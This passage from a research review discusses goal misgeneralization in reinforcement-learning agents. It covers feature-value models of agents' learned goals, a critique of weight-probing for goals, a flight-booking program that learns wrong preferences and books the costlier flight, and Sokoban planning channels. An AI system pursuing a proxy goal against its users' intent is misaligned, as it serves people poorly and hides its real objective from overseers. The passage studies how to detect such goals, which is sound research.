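Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did, but in the earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the agent followed colour, choosing the yellow gem over the red line. The feature an agent follows evidently depends on details of the objects or the training. Brown and Young also found that agents still valued features of their first goal after training on a second. If the two goals shared a feature, agents valued it more strongly and learned less about the new one.

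Brown and Young explain these effects with a model in which an object's score is the sum of the values of its features. Each stage of training raises the score of the current goal to a fixed level. In a simplified version, every feature is equally easy to learn and the fixed level is 2. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 1 each. If the next goal is a red ring, "red" already supplies 1 of the 2 points, so "red" and "ring" gain only 0.5 each:

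| Training | Red | Black | Cross | Ring | Score of red cross | Score of red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Red cross, then black ring | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |

In the second row, the agent has just learned to reach red rings but would still prefer a red cross. The ring's value is also only half what it is after training on a black ring, because part of the score came from "red".

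The full model allows some features to be easier to learn than others and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. Brown and Young fitted its 57 adjustable settings to 298 agents, 190 of which had trained with an irrelevant object in the maze. The model predicted choices better than the alternatives they tried. When fitted only to agents trained in one stage, it also predicted the choices of agents trained in two. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so the order explained little of the overall variation. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, and all the agents used the same architecture and learning method.

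This kind of prediction is like predicting whether a bracket network will count or check nesting, but it uses the training history instead of the network's internals. It also doesn't show what the scores correspond to inside an agent.

### Looking for a goal inside an agent

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or from a network's internals. As evidence about internals, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks on one of two tasks. Both tasks were to separate two clouds of random points, but the clouds' positions and spreads differed between the tasks. Linear and nonlinear probes trained to identify a network's task from its raw weights did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different sets of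 weights can serve the same goal.

The experiment doesn't support such a general claim. A network's weights determine all its answers. Unless the same dividing line works for both tasks, running the network on points from each is enough to identify its task, so the weights must contain that information.

A very small linear network shows how a probe of the weights could fail to identify the task. Suppose the network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, and one task requires an overall factor of 6 and the other −6. The weights could be 2 and 3 or −2 and −3 for the first task, and 2 and −3 or −2 and 3 for the second. Neither weight is informative alone, but their product identifies the task. In a larger network with several layers, a probe would have to learn which products to add together. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the limitations of their probes could explain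 the failure, but they consider this less likely because both types of probe failed.

The choice of networks is also a problem. They were classifiers, so the experiment tested goals only if a learned rule counts as a goal. If a functional definition of a goal is enough, the networks' answers already show what their goals are.

In a simpler system, the goal and any mistake in it can be read from the weights, because the designers decided what each weight means. Shah and colleagues describe a program that learns from a user called Alice which flights to book. It gives one weight each to cost, number of stops and flying at night. Alice's own weights are −1, −5 and −3, but the program learns 1, −5 and 2. Both sets explain her past choices, because she always chose the flight without a stop. Suppose she can now choose between a nonstop daytime flight that costs 4 units and a nonstop night flight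 that costs 8. Alice's weights give scores of −4 and −11, so she would take the daytime flight. The program's weights give 4 and 10, so it books the more expensive night flight.

Rajcic and Søgaard also make a conceptual argument that doesn't depend on their experiment. A mouse that runs towards cheese may be seeking that piece of cheese, any food or anything yellow, and no finite set of tests can exclude every such description of its goal. This is true, but tests can exclude some of them. In CoinRun, for example, a test with a passable wall showed that the agent was not trying to stop at the wall.

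Researchers have found plans inside an agent. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a network trained by reinforcement learning to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Some of the network's activations form grids, called channels, that match the board. In many of these channels, a high value on a square means that a box or the player will later move from that square in a particular direction. Together, these path channels map the planned route.

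The network builds the route forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and remove its last steps, so that another path can replace it. To test whether the network uses its path channels, the researchers stopped them from carrying information from one move to the next. Disabling all 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percentage points, compared with 10.5 points for the 37 other channels. Disabling a random selection of 37 path channels still lowered it by 41.3 points. Changing the channels for the movement of boxes and the player made the network take a move chosen by the researchers in 88.1% of cases.

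An agent could plan equally well for a proxy, so a plan isn't the same as a goal. But if a plan starts partly from the intended result, researchers can ask which feature of the level it starts from. In Sokoban, they could train an agent on levels where every target is next to a coloured marker, then move the markers away from the targets. An agent that pushed boxes to the markers would meet all four conditions. Sokoban's rules are exact, and a search program can find the shortest solution to small levels, so researchers could also tell whether an agent was pushing boxes to the wrong place or planning poorly.

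Mazes would be even easier. A shortest-path algorithm gives the best route to the cheese or to the corner, and researchers can already train agents that go to the wrong one. They would then need to trace how such an agent chooses its route, as Taufeeque and colleagues did for Sokoban.

In familiar levels, the plan would start from the same area whether the agent was pursuing the target or the marker. Researchers could tell which one it was pursuing by suppressing the activations that represent the target's position while leaving those for the marker unchanged. If the backward part of the plan still formed, they could predict that the agent would follow the marker in levels where the two were apart, before testing it on any such level.
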